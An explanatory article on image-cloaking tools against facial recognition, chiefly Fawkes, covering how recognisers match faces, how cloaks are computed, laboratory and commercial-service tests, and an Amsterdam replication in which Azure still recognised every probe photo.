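# Image cloaking against facial recognition: Fawkes, its successors, and whether they protect people or only delay recognition

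## How a recogniser learns a face, and where a cloak can interfere

Image cloaking makes small, computed changes to the pixels of a person's photo to mislead facial recognition software. The owner applies the cloak before posting the photo, and friends can still recognise the person in it. A face recogniser that takes in the cloaked photo records the person's features wrongly, so it should fail to name them in a new, unaltered photo, such as one from a shop camera. The best-known cloaking tool is Fawkes, which a University of Chicago group released in 2020; LowKey, from 2021, has the same purpose. Researchers still disagree about whether such tools protect people or only delay their recognition.

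The recognisers at issue perform identification: they take a photo of an unknown face and search a collection of known faces for a match. Unlocking a phone with one's face is a different task, verification, in which the phone compares its owner with a single record that the owner chose to create. Identification needs no such cooperation. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against facial recognition, give this as the reason why most of those tools target identification. (Wenger and Shan also led the work on Fawkes, so theirs is an informed view of the field but not a detached one.)

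### From photograph to name

The operator, meaning whoever runs the recogniser, starts by collecting three kinds of photo. Training photos, used only to train the software, come from academic datasets, private collections and social media, according to Wenger and colleagues. Gallery photos, the stored pictures of people whose names the operator knows, come mostly from the internet or government files. The FBI's database alone covered nearly 200 million US residents by 2021, because many states give the bureau access to driving-licence pictures. Probe photos, the new pictures of people the operator wants to identify, come from police body cameras, surveillance systems and social media. A probe photo can also become a gallery photo. For example, US border authorities add pictures of arriving foreign travellers to a larger government database.

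Few of these pictures are neat portraits, so software finds each face, crops away the rest of the image, and adjusts the crop to a standard size and often a standard position. This step also discards some pictures. For example, Amazon's cloud recognition service, Rekognition, by default rejects faces that are too small, too blurred, too dark or turned too far away, according to the *IndexFaces* page of Amazon Web Services' documentation.

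The cropped face then passes through the feature extractor, a neural network that turns the image into a list of numbers, the embedding. What counts is the distance between embeddings: two photos of one person should lie close together, and photos of two different people far apart. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, showed how to train a network for exactly this. They took photos in threes: an anchor *a*, another photo *p* of the same person, and a photo *n* of somebody else. Training pushed the network *f* towards satisfying, for every such triplet,

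‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

FaceNet's training required the squared distance between the embeddings of two photos of one person to be smaller than the squared distance from the first photo's embedding to a stranger's, by a margin α that Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. Each embedding is a vector of 128 numbers with length one, so squared distances run from 0 to 4. In one example, with photos taken under different lighting and at different angles, a cut-off of 1.1 separated every same-person pair from every different-person pair.

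Training of this kind takes a lot of data and computing time. FaceNet needed between 100 and 200 million face images of about eight million people, and 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of computers. But an extractor only has to be trained once, and it then works on people who were not in the training data. Schroff and colleagues tested FaceNet on about a million photos of such people. Wenger and colleagues report that large companies and government agencies often skip the training and buy or license a finished extractor.

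The operator runs every gallery photo through the extractor and files the resulting embedding under the person's name. Rekognition keeps only the embeddings. The system later crops a probe photo the same way, runs it through the same extractor, and compares the new embedding with those in the gallery.

### Two ways of matching

One way to make the comparison is to train a classifier. The operator keeps the finished extractor as it is, adds a few layers on top, and trains only those layers to output the right name for each gallery photo. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes this practice, called transfer learning, as a common way to build a recogniser at reasonable cost. The new layers in effect divide the embedding space into one region per name, and a probe photo gets the name of the region its embedding falls in. To add a person, the operator has to retrain the layers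 with that person's photos included.

The alternative is a nearest-neighbour search. The system measures the distance from the probe's embedding to those in the gallery and returns the closest one, or the *k* closest, provided they lie within a cut-off distance. Adding a person requires no training. The operator computes an embedding, stores it with a name, and can search for that person immediately.

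Vendors' vocabulary blurs the difference between adding a face and retraining the model. Microsoft's *Use the PersonDirectory data structure (preview)*, a guide to the company's face service, says that older groups of people need a "Train" call after each addition, while the newer directory, which holds up to 20 million people, updates automatically. Customers of the directory choose the recognition model from a short list of numbered versions, so an upload adds a record without changing the model.

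The extractor learned to tell faces apart before it received the user's photos, and it will produce an embedding for any face. A cloak can spoil the reference that the operator stores under the user's name. The usual description of cloaking, that it stops a model from learning someone's face, therefore tends to get the mechanism wrong.

The matching method also matters when the gallery holds both cloaked and clean photos of a person. A classifier trains on all of them together, so the cloaked photos can shift the region it assigns to that person away from their true face. A nearest-neighbour search compares the probe with each photo separately, so a single clean photo may be close enough to produce a match.

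### Poisoning, evasion and the gallery

Wenger and colleagues divide the pipeline into five stages: collecting images, preprocessing them, training the extractor, building the gallery, and matching a probe. People can interfere at any stage. For example, platforms can block scrapers during collection, and a patterned T-shirt can stop software from detecting its wearer. Cloaking interferes later in the pipeline.

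Poisoning means altering the data from which an operator builds a recogniser, so that it later errs on unaltered photos. Poisoning the extractor itself takes a great many altered photos. Some researchers have designed "unlearnable" images, whose added noise makes a network behave in training as if it had nothing left to learn from them. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of such techniques, classes these images separately from Fawkes and LowKey. They are a weak personal remedy because one person supplies only a handful of photos to a training set of millions, and an operator who notices the damage can discard the set and find another. They also have no effect on an operator who licensed a finished extractor.

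Poisoning the gallery requires far less of the user. It can work even when the extractor is intact, as long as the photos filed under the user's name yield the wrong embeddings. Fawkes and LowKey both take this approach. Wenger and colleagues note that Fawkes assumes a classifier and LowKey a nearest-neighbour search. In both cases the gallery photo is altered and the probe photo is clean, which suits someone who controls their own posts but not the cameras they walk past.

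Evasion alters the probe and leaves the gallery unchanged, either by editing the image digitally or by changing what the camera records, for example with printed glasses. It can help a person whose clean photos have been online for years much more than gallery poisoning can. But it protects only the picture or moment it is applied to.

The terms "poisoning" and "evasion" come from machine-learning security and fit the gallery imperfectly. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, when a finished model processes new data. By that definition, Fawkes poisons a classifier, because the classifier trains on the cloaked photos. A nearest-neighbour system does not train on its gallery, so a cloaked gallery photo misleads a finished extractor just as an altered probe would. However, an altered probe needs to succeed only once,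 while an altered gallery photo has to mislead every later search and, as Zhang and colleagues stress, its owner cannot revise it after release.

### How a faint change moves an embedding

A cloak exploits a weakness that Szegedy and colleagues found in image-classifying networks in 2013. Adding a faint pattern δ, called an adversarial perturbation, to almost any image *x* can change the network's answer even though *x* + δ looks identical to *x*. The pattern works because software computes it from the network itself; random specks of the same strength would do very little.

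A network is a long chain of arithmetic, so cloaking software can calculate, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it slightly would move the photo's embedding away from the person's true one. One of FaceNet's networks takes in 220 by 220 pixels with three colour values each, about 145,000 numbers, and many changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the embedding. The software repeats the calculation in small steps and keeps the total change under a limit so that the photo still looks right. Researchers have not fully settled why networks are so sensitive to these changes, but NIST suggests that they may rely on image features that do not match human perception.

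This calculation requires the network's internal settings, which a commercial operator has no reason to share. Cloaking tools therefore compute the cloak on a surrogate model, another feature extractor that the toolmaker can obtain. They rely on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network often misleads another that was trained separately. This happens partly because networks built for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries. NIST also cites work showing that transfer depends on how vulnerable the target model is and how complex the surrogate is.

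A user who cannot test a cloak on the operator's own system can only rely on its effect transferring to that system, and transfer can fail. Shan and colleagues note that an earlier poisoning technique, which made a model misjudge one chosen image, transferred between models in only 30% of cases, even when they had the same training data.

### Clearview AI and the earlier remedies

In January 2020, *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (Hill, 2020), a New York Times investigation, described Clearview AI, a small American company with a database of more than three billion images. Clearview claimed to have scraped them from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites. DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020) reported the same day that the company had been selling its software to local police forces for at least two years.

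Four Canadian privacy authorities investigated Clearview, and their joint report, attached to the Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Order P21-08*, explains how the system worked. A crawler searched public web pages and collected any image with a face in it, along with the title, description and link. A neural network turned each face into 512 numbers, called an embedding. When a customer uploaded a photo, the system computed the embedding of the face in it, compared it with every stored one, and returned the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. Clearview said that it held no names or addresses, but the linked page would often supply the name.

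On this description, Clearview ran a similarity search over an enormous number of stored embeddings. Shan and colleagues, who cite the company as the case that showed the need for Fawkes, wrote that it had "trained a massive model" able to recognise millions of people. But the network was only one component. The embeddings of those people's faces were kept in a database, which could include anyone whose photo appeared on a public web page.

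People who wanted to resist facial recognition had few suitable tools. Designs for make-up that confuses face detectors date from 2010, and printed eyeglass frames that cause a recogniser to misidentify the wearer date from 2016. Stickers for hats and bright patches for sweatshirts followed. Shan and colleagues objected that such accessories are too conspicuous for normal use and that designing them requires full access to the exact model doing the recognising. The second objection does not apply to all accessories, since the table of tools that Wenger and colleagues compiled a year later includes glasses and T-shirts that do not need such access. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) optimised face patterns against several recognisers at once. The patterns degraded the performance of all the models they tested in simulation, and they reported promising results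 with real people.

The more basic problem for people who post photos is that they would have to wear a disguise in every holiday snapshot and profile picture to keep their undisguised face out of a scraped gallery.

Software that edits the face in a finished photo removes that burden. Researchers had tried averaging faces together, repainting parts of them and generating new ones. The results still look human, but Wenger and colleagues point out that they tend to differ from the original in face shape, skin tone and hair colour. A portrait posted online loses most of its purpose if friends no longer recognise the person in it. Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes to change only the face's embedding and leave its appearance as it was.

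## Fawkes in 2020: how the cloak is computed and what the laboratory tests found

Shan and colleagues built Fawkes for a person with a laptop, some photos to post and a copy of a face-recognition network. The software alters the photos on that person's computer before they go online. It was meant to work against an operator who scrapes public photos to recognise as many people as possible, as Clearview did. They did not design it to resist a platform such as Facebook, which has direct access to its users' photos, or someone who is looking for one particular person and could hire a private investigator instead.

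### Choosing a target person

The most obvious way to compute a cloak is to move the photo's embedding as far as possible from its true position:

max_δ Dist(Φ(x), Φ(x ⊕ δ)), subject to |δ| < ρ

Here *x* is the clean photo, δ is the cloak, and *x* ⊕ δ is the cloaked photo. Φ is the feature extractor, so Φ(*x*) is the photo's embedding. Dist is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, |δ| measures how visible the cloak is, and ρ is the most visibility the user will accept.

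Fawkes approaches this problem indirectly, by moving each photo's embedding towards the embedding of a target, another person whose face the extractor maps far from the user's. The embedding space is so complex that the software needs a target to search it quickly. Without one, the photo's embedding could also end up at extreme values, which an operator could easily spot.

To find a target, the software picks *K* people at random from a public dataset of named faces. It averages the embeddings of each candidate's photos to get that candidate's centroid, *C*ₖ. Then it applies the following rule to *X*, the set of photos that the user wants to post:

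T = argmaxₖ min_{x ∈ X} Dist(Φ(x), Cₖ)

For each candidate, the software finds the smallest distance between any of the user's photos and the candidate's centroid. It chooses the candidate for whom this distance is largest. Suppose Alice's three photos lie at distances of 9, 8 and 2 from Carl's centroid, and 6, 6 and 5 from Diana's. Carl's centroid is farther away on average, but one of the photos is close to it, so the software chooses Diana.

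The operator's system does not need to contain the target, and Shan and colleagues made sure that it did not in their experiments. The cloak has to move the user's photos far from the user's real face in feature space, and the target only sets the direction.

Fawkes then pairs each of the user's photos with a randomly chosen photo of the target and computes a separate cloak for each pair. The cloaks therefore differ from photo to photo. According to Shan and colleagues, this makes them hard for an operator to detect and remove.

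### Moving the embedding within a budget

For each pair, the software looks for the cloak that minimises this quantity:

Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0)

The first term is the distance between the embeddings of the cloaked photo and the target's photo, *x*_T. The second is a penalty for visibility, which is zero as long as the cloak stays within the budget ρ. Beyond the budget the penalty rises steeply, because Shan and colleagues set λ to 10¹⁰. An overshoot of 0.0001 would add a million to the total, far more than any reduction in distance could offset.

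The software changes the clean photo in 1,000 small steps. It expresses each pixel value through the tanh function, which keeps the values between 0 and 255, the range an image file can store.

Most of this method comes from an earlier paper with two of the same senior researchers. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) used it for evasion, altering a photo so that an already trained classifier would mislabel it. They argued that each layer of a network receives only the previous layer's output. If an altered photo and a target photo produce exactly the same values at some layer, every later layer must treat them alike, however the operator has trained those layers.

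Fawkes reverses this argument. An operator who adds new layers to a ready-made extractor trains them on embeddings alone. If the embeddings of Alice's cloaked photos matched the target's, the training would be the same as if someone had labeled the target's photos "Alice". In practice, the limit on how much a cloak can change a photo prevents an exact match, so the embeddings of the cloaked photos are only close to the target's.

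### What a budget of 0.007 looks like

Fawkes uses DSSIM, the structural dissimilarity index, to measure how visible a cloak is. Wang and colleagues preferred it to a total of pixel differences because such totals fail to capture what people see as distortion. Slightly brightening a whole photo, for example, changes every pixel but is harder to notice than a small blotch on a cheek, which changes only a few.

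DSSIM comes from a similarity score, SSIM, which compares small windows at the same position in the two images:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of their pixel values, which reflect contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ reflects how far light and dark areas coincide. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ only prevent division by numbers near zero. Two identical windows score 1. The software averages the scores over the image, and the usual conversion, DSSIM = (1 − SSIM)/2, turns the average into a number from 0 for identical images up to 1.

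Shan and colleagues set ρ at 0.007, which corresponds to an average SSIM of 0.986. They describe a cloak of that strength as barely detectable by the naked eye on a full-size colour image, and cite earlier work reporting that people cannot see changes with a DSSIM of up to 0.2.

That comparison is misleading. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, asked online workers to tell altered faces from unaltered ones. Eleven people judged each image, and the majority answer counted. The alterations came from four methods other than Fawkes. At an average DSSIM of about 0.015, the workers did roughly as well as guessing. At 0.056, about a quarter of the supposed limit, they were right about 99% of the images in the test of one method, Square.

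The survey also casts doubt on DSSIM as a measure of how visible a change is. Two methods produced changes with the same average DSSIM of 0.033, but the workers judged 54% of the images correctly for one method and 71% for the other. The workers had seen an example of a heavily altered face beforehand, so they were probably more alert than someone scrolling past a friend's photo. An average DSSIM of 0.007 is lower than any in the survey, and the results don't suggest that Fawkes's cloaks are obvious on small pictures.

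In *Oriole*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) found Fawkes cloaks imperceptible on small dataset pictures but plainly visible on large photos. They ran Fawkes with the same budget and the same 1,000 steps on 54 high-quality photos of more than three million pixels each. One boy's face acquired wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots. Chen and colleagues expected people to be reluctant to post the results. Ordinary phone photos are at least as large, so the finding for large photos is the one that matters to most users.

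The public version of Fawkes lets users choose between low, mid and high modes. The higher modes give stronger protection but change the photo more. Shan and colleagues put the processing time at about a minute per photo on a computer without a graphics processor.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A cloaked photo has a misleading embedding. The following simplified example illustrates why a clean probe would then get somebody else's name. It reduces embeddings to two numbers and assumes that the operator returns the name of the closest person.

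Suppose a recognition system represents each photo as an embedding with two coordinates. Alice's clean photos have embeddings at (0,0), and another person in the system, B, is at (3,1). Alice has posted only cloaked photos, which have embeddings at (9,0), and the operator has stored them under her name. A camera now takes a clean picture of her, with an embedding at (0,0). Its distance to B is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and its distance to the photos stored as Alice is 9, so the system returns B as the closer match.

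Now suppose the operator uses a different extractor from the one Alice used to compute her cloaks, and the cloaks transfer badly. In the operator's embedding space, they move her photos only to (1.5,0). The clean probe is 1.5 from "Alice" and 3.2 from B, so the system recognises her. Alice posts the same photos in both cases and cannot tell which one has occurred.

A cloak can protect Alice even if it transfers imperfectly. Along this line, she escapes recognition once her cloaked photos are more than 3.2 from her true position, about 35% of the original shift of 9. The shift she needs depends on who else is in the system. If a third person, C, were at (1,0.5), only 1.1 away from Alice's real face, even the badly transferred cloak would protect her. If the only other person were at (−10,0), "Alice" at (9,0) would still be the closest match, and the system would recognise her even though the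 cloak had transferred perfectly.

A search with a cut-off distance can return no match. With a cut-off of 2, it would return nobody for the probe when Alice's cloaked photos are at (9,0), whether or not B exists. A classifier without a cut-off always returns one of its names, so if it doesn't match the probe to Alice, it matches it to someone else.

### The tests and their design

Shan and colleagues found few large face-recognition networks to download, so they trained four feature extractors themselves. They trained two types of network, DenseNet-121 (7 million parameters) and InceptionResNet V2 (over 54 million), on each of two photo collections, VGGFace2 (3.14 million pictures of 8,631 people) and WebFace (about 475,000 pictures of 10,575 people).

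In most of the tests, the operator uses transfer learning, building a classifier on one of these extractors to name the people in a smaller collection. This is realistic for an operator with few photos per person. Wang and colleagues had shown that a classifier built on a ready-made network and trained on ten photos each of 65 people could name them with 93% accuracy, whereas the same type of network trained from scratch on those photos did little better than guessing.

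The smaller collections were PubFig and FaceScrub. PubFig contains 65 public figures, with 90 training photos and 10 test photos each. FaceScrub is larger, although Shan and colleagues give its size as 530 people in one place and 344 in another. Without cloaks, the operator's classifiers correctly identified the person in 90% to 96% of test photos, so even an unprotected person would have gone unrecognized in 4% to 10% of them.

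For each run, Shan and colleagues chose one person at random as the user. The operator trained a model on that person's cloaked photos and everyone else's clean ones, then tried to identify clean photos of the user that were not in the training data. The protection rate is the share of those photos that the model got wrong. The reported rates are averages over ten runs, so a PubFig result is based on about 100 photos of at most ten people. All of them are public figures, who are photographed more often and probably in better conditions than most people who would want to use the tool.

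When the user and the operator had the same extractor, the protection rate was 100% for all four extractors at a budget of 0.007. In one test on FaceScrub, any budget above 0.005 was enough. This confirms that the optimisation works and that a faint cloak can move an embedding a long way. But it is the easiest case, because the software computed the cloak on the same network that the operator later used to process the cloaked images.

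### Making the cloaks transfer

The effect shrank when Shan and colleagues computed cloaks on one extractor, a DenseNet trained with VGGFace2, and then passed the cloaked photos through another, an InceptionResNet trained with WebFace. The cloaks moved the embeddings only slightly towards the target, as in the second case of the worked example.

They solved this by giving each surrogate model ten more rounds of training on photos with perturbations designed to mislead it. This procedure, called adversarial training, makes a network less sensitive to small changes in the image. The network becomes harder to mislead, but earlier research had found that perturbations computed on such a network tend to work on a wider range of networks. A cloak that exploits a quirk of one surrogate may fail on other networks. Adversarial training removes many of those quirks, so a cloak that still works on the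 surrogate is more likely to work on other networks too.

Adversarially trained surrogates greatly improved protection. Shan and colleagues paired each of four such surrogates with each of the operator's four ordinary extractors and tested every pair on PubFig and FaceScrub, which gave 32 results. The protection rate was 100% in 27 of them, and the lowest was 95%.

Similarity between the networks does not seem to explain why the cloaks transferred so well. Many of the combinations shared a training collection or a type of network, but the results for those that shared neither were all 100%, and the few lower figures came from more closely related pairs. The differences are small enough to be due to which ten people the runs happened to select. The limited variety of networks is a more serious concern. All of them came from one laboratory, and none of the operator's extractors in these 32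 tests had undergone adversarial training.

Shan and colleagues also tested an operator who trains a network from scratch. They chose a user from the WebFace collection, computed cloaks on an adversarially trained surrogate model that had been trained on VGGFace2, and replaced the user's clean photos with cloaked ones. The operator then trained a model on all of WebFace, and it misidentified every clean photo of the user. In this test the extractor's training data included the cloaked photos, but they showed only one person among more than 10,000.

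Chen and colleagues independently reproduced Fawkes, mainly in order to defeat it. They took a person with 100 photos from PubFig83, the full version of the PubFig collection, and used half for training and half for testing, with a slightly larger budget of 0.008. Across four recognisers, accuracy was 96% to 98% without cloaks and 11% to 21% with them, a protection rate of 79% to 89%. The effect is clearly real, but it was weaker in their test than the 95% or more that Shan and colleagues reported.

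Researchers built all these recognisers from public components. Shan and colleagues also tried their cloaks on commercial services, which are a harder test because their extractors are secret.

### Small systems protect less

The worked example suggests that a cloak needs the model to include other people with features similar enough for the user's photos to be matched to them instead. Shan and colleagues tested this with models that could name only 2 to 10 people from PubFig, while the user and the operator shared a feature extractor. The protection rate was 68% with two people in the model and above 99% with more than six.

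The 68% misidentification rate is only 18 percentage points above chance, because a system guessing at random between two names would misidentify the user half the time. The large databases that prompted the work on Fawkes contain enough people to avoid this problem, but a doorbell camera set up to recognize one household, or an office system for a handful of staff, could easily have too few. Perfect transfer would not help in those cases, because the test already assumed it.

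### When clean photos leak

The discussion so far assumes that the operator has only cloaked photos of the user. The last step of the Fawkes procedure is to keep uncloaked photos from the operator, and the user has to do this without the software's help. Uncloaked photos can still appear online when friends post group pictures, newspapers publish photos, or users forget to run the tool. Shan and colleagues advise users to remove their name tags from other people's posts, but they acknowledge that someone could restore the tags by comparing friend lists.

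Fawkes protects a user much less if even a small share of their photos in the tracker's training data are uncloaked. In a test on FaceScrub, the protection rate fell below 39% once that share passed about 15%. The user and the tracker again had the same feature extractor, the condition in which cloaks work best.

This happens because a classifier has to find a rule that groups all the photos labelled "Alice". It may assign her the regions around her cloaked photos and her real face, possibly with everything in between, or it may rely on features that the cloak left unchanged. In each case, the classifier can again match a clean probe to her name.

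One remedy is to post more cloaked photos, which reduces the share of clean ones. Alice would need at least 91 cloaked photos to keep 16 clean ones below 15% of the total. This can help against a classifier, but not against a nearest-neighbour search, where one clean photo may be enough to identify her.

### Decoy accounts

Shan and colleagues propose a more elaborate remedy called a Sybil account, after the security term for a false identity. Alice opens a second account under another name and fills it with pictures of another face, which she can take from public sources, get from a friend or generate by computer. Fawkes then cloaks these decoy pictures so that their embeddings are close to those of her own uncloaked photos.

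An operator who scrapes both accounts now has two sets of pictures with almost the same embeddings but different names. If some of Alice's clean photos leak, their embeddings fall in the same region as those of the decoy pictures. The classifier has to draw extra boundaries there, so it is more likely to mistake a clean test photo of Alice for the decoy.

With one decoy picture for each cloaked photo the user had posted online, the protection rate stayed above 87% as long as fewer than about 31% of the user's photos were uncloaked. Doubling the number of decoy pictures raised the rate by another 5.5%. With cloaking alone, the rate had already dropped below 39% at half that share of uncloaked photos. When Shan and colleagues write in their abstract that Fawkes maintains more than 80% protection despite leaked photos, they are describing Fawkes used with a decoy account.

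These results depend on three generous assumptions: the user knows which extractor the operator has, the operator collects the decoy pictures along with the real ones, and nobody connects the two accounts. Shan and colleagues relaxed the first assumption by computing decoy pictures that worked on all four networks at once. At the same level of leakage, the average protection rate across the four then stayed above 65%. That is much better than with no decoy, but roughly one probe in three could still identify the user.

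A decoy also gives the operator's system a consistent but false name for Alice's real face. The system could track her from one camera to the next under that name, and the operator would learn who she is as soon as anyone linked the accounts. If a search returns the *k* closest matches instead of a single name, the list might well include both the decoy and a leaked clean photo.

### Attempts to remove or detect the cloaks

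Shan and colleagues also considered an operator who knows about cloaking and tries to undo it. They trained the operator's models on FaceScrub and assumed the worst case for the user, in which the operator knows the exact extractor used to compute the cloaks. The surrogate was one of the adversarially trained networks.

Simple image processing did not help the operator:

| What the operator did to the photos | Protection rate | Effect on recognising other people |
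|---|---|---|
| Small rotations, shifts and zooms | 100% | None reported |
| Blurring | Above 98% | Accuracy fell by up to 18% |
| Adding random noise | About 100% | Accuracy fell |
| JPEG compression | Fell as compression increased | Accuracy fell by more |

Social networks compress photos when people upload them, so the JPEG result matters even if no operator tries to remove a cloak. Heavy compression weakens the cloaks, but it damages ordinary recognition more. Cloaks are faint, but they evidently do not consist of fine detail that blurring would remove. An operator who tries to remove them this way loses accuracy on everyone else for little gain.

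Detecting cloaked photos is more promising. Existing methods for finding poisoned data look for a few odd items among many normal ones, so they fail if all of a person's photos are cloaked. But an operator who happens to have photos of the target can notice that the user's and the target's embeddings are suspiciously similar for two different people. In the test, the distance between the user's cloaked photos and the target's was three standard deviations below the average distance between two people.

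The user can avoid this by stopping the optimisation early. Shan and colleagues stopped it when a photo's distance to the target had fallen to 20% of its original value. The protection rate remained at 100%, and the similarity was no longer conspicuous.

An operator with some clean photos of the user can also look for signs of cloaking. The embeddings of one person's photos normally form a single cluster, but a mix of clean and cloaked photos forms two. The operator can split each person's photos into two groups and look for people whose groups are unusually far apart. For Fawkes users, the gap was three standard deviations above normal. Choosing a target at an average distance, instead of the most distant one available, brought the gap back within one standard deviation of normal, and protection again stayed at 100%.

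Both ways of avoiding detection make the cloak shift the embedding less. Shan and colleagues tested them with a shared extractor, as in their first experiment, where the cloak moved the embedding much further than it needed to. A user whose cloak has to transfer to a different extractor may have no such margin. In the worked example, a cloak that keeps only a third of its effect on the operator's network moves Alice from (0,0) to (3,0), just short of the 3.2 she needs, and any further reduction would leave her further short. The tests therefore show that a cloak can be strong or hard to detect statistically under ideal conditions, but not how much of both a user would get in practice.

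The most effective countermeasure was to use a feature extractor with more adversarial training than the user's surrogate. Shan and colleagues gave the operator an extractor with 20 rounds of this training, while the user's surrogate had only 3, and the protection rate dropped to 64%. Adversarial training had helped the cloaks transfer between models, but here it made the operator's network less sensitive to them. They note that such training usually reduces a model's accuracy on normal photos somewhat, although they accept that future research might lessen this loss.

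Shan and colleagues say the user can respond by allowing a more visible cloak. Above a DSSIM of 0.01, protection against the same recogniser returned to 100%. A cloak that strong would be noticeable on a large photo, where Chen and colleagues could already see spots and shadows at 0.007. The user also has to decide whether to accept these visible changes before posting the photo, without knowing how robust the recogniser that eventually processes it will be. Shan and colleagues did not claim that Fawkes was future-proof.

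## 2020 to April 2021: Fawkes against Microsoft, Amazon and Face++

Shan and colleagues tested their cloaks on three commercial services: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++, owned by the Chinese company Megvii. By February 2020 they had reported complete success against all three. Within a year, two students in Amsterdam found that Azure still recognised every probe photo despite the released software's cloaks, and the Fawkes team announced that Azure had changed.

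### One face on three services

The test used 82 photos of one co-author. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 to each service under the co-author's name and kept the other 32 uncloaked to test recognition. They computed two sets of cloaks for the uploaded photos, one using an ordinary surrogate model and one using an adversarially trained surrogate.

The ordinary cloaks gave a protection rate of 100% on Azure, 34% on Rekognition (11 of the 32 probes) and 0% on Face++. The cloaks from the adversarially trained surrogate gave 100% on all three. Press coverage mostly repeated the second result. Vice, for example, reported that Fawkes had fooled the three companies' systems every time. But protection on Face++ depended on the choice of surrogate, and nobody can tell from looking at a cloaked photo whether it will work there.

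The Rekognition result also suggests that the cloaks can work against a nearest-neighbour search, and not only against the trained classifier that Fawkes assumes, at least when the gallery contains no clean photos of the user.

Thirty-two probes are too few to establish a protection rate of 100%. If the true rate for this person were 91%, all 32 probes would still be misidentified about one time in twenty. More importantly, all the photos showed the same face, so the test could not measure how much protection varies from person to person.

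For a master's thesis at Central Washington University, *Bias and Fairness of Evasion Attacks in Image Perturbation*, Qin (2021) cloaked photos of people of different races and genders with Fawkes 0.3.2 and tested them on classifiers built on Microsoft's face service. The default settings worked well for light-skinned women and poorly for dark-skinned men, with statistically significant differences. Qin tested evasion, with the cloak on the probe and clean photos in the gallery, and measured the service's confidence in its answer, so the thesis doesn't show how often a cloaked gallery would fail for each group. The results are still a good reason not to generalise from one co-author.

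A larger gallery like Clearview's would include many more people the system could mistake the user for, but it would probably also include uncloaked photos of the user that friends had posted or that were online before Fawkes existed.

### The release and the New York Times test

The Fawkes code repository dates from May 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy* (jake, 2020), published on the technology news site LWN on 22 July, reported that the tool was available under a BSD licence, which lets anyone, including companies that sell face recognition, use and modify the code.

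In early August, Hill (2020), in *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*, reported more than 50,000 downloads of Fawkes. UChicago CS, the University of Chicago's computer science department, corrected this to nearly 100,000 as of 3 August. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) reports more than 500,000 by April 2021 and more than 840,000 by early May 2022. UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* puts the final count at close to a million. These download counts include people who tried the program once or downloaded several versions, and they don't measure how many cloaked photos were posted online.

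Hill, the New York Times reporter who had exposed Clearview, asked the team to cloak some family pictures. The changes were easy to see. Hill looked "ghoulish", her three-year-old daughter seemed to have grown facial hair, and her husband appeared to have a black eye.

The team gave several explanations for the distortion. Shan had set the changes to their maximum to make sure that Hill's experiment worked. The software also chose as its target the face least like the user's in a database of celebrities, usually someone of the opposite sex. "Women get mustaches, and guys get extra eyelashes or eye shadow," said Ben Zhao, one of the two professors on the project. According to UChicago CS, the team replied to the article that some of the distortion came from outlier samples in a public dataset, and that it had already updated the software.

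Version 0.3 included a new method of choosing targets. In the release note, Shan and colleagues said it made visible artefacts much less likely and urged anyone who had tried version 0.1 or 0.2 to switch.

Hill had uploaded the original and cloaked pictures to Facebook, which tagged her in the original but not in the cloaked version. This apparent success tested evasion rather than poisoning, which the team had built Fawkes to do. Facebook's system had already learned her face from clean photos and failed to recognise her in one altered picture.

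Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, ran a version of the same experiment on his own system and told Hill that the cloaks did not interfere with it. He gave no figures and had a commercial interest in the answer. He also said that Clearview could use cloaked pictures to get better at interpreting altered images.

Zhao rejected this last idea. He told UChicago CS that training on cloaked photos would corrupt Clearview's model, because the model could not distinguish a person's cloaked photos from the uncloaked ones. He may be right about photos scraped from the web, but an operator could also download Fawkes and run it on photos of people it had already identified, and would then know which ones were cloaked. Six months later, the Fawkes team suspected Microsoft of training its system against the tool.

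### The Amsterdam replication

In January 2021, Janssen and Carton repeated the Azure test with version 0.3.1 of the public Fawkes software (*An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*). They took 101 high-resolution photos of one of themselves in varied lighting and poses. They cloaked 70 of these, chosen at random, and uploaded them to Azure with photos of 40 other people from a research dataset. They used the remaining 31 photos, uncloaked, to test whether Azure could recognize the person.

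When no gallery photos were cloaked, Azure identified all 31 probes correctly, with an average confidence of 96.6%. Janssen and Carton then tried three of the tool's settings. They also compared cloaks that all aimed at one target person with cloaks made using the tool's separate-target option, and tested galleries in which only half of the user's photos were cloaked.

Azure identified all 31 probes correctly in every one of these tests. Only its average confidence changed:

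| Setting | Visibility budget (DSSIM) | Optimisation steps | One target | Separate targets | Half the photos clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min | 0.002 | 20 | 93.1% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| Mid | 0.005 | 200 | 88.9% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| High | 0.008 | Up to 500 | 79.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The cloaks clearly had an effect, and stronger cloaks had a larger one, but the protection rate stayed at zero throughout. In terms of the two-dimensional example, the cloaks moved Alice's stored photos away from her real face, but not far enough for anyone else to become the closest match.

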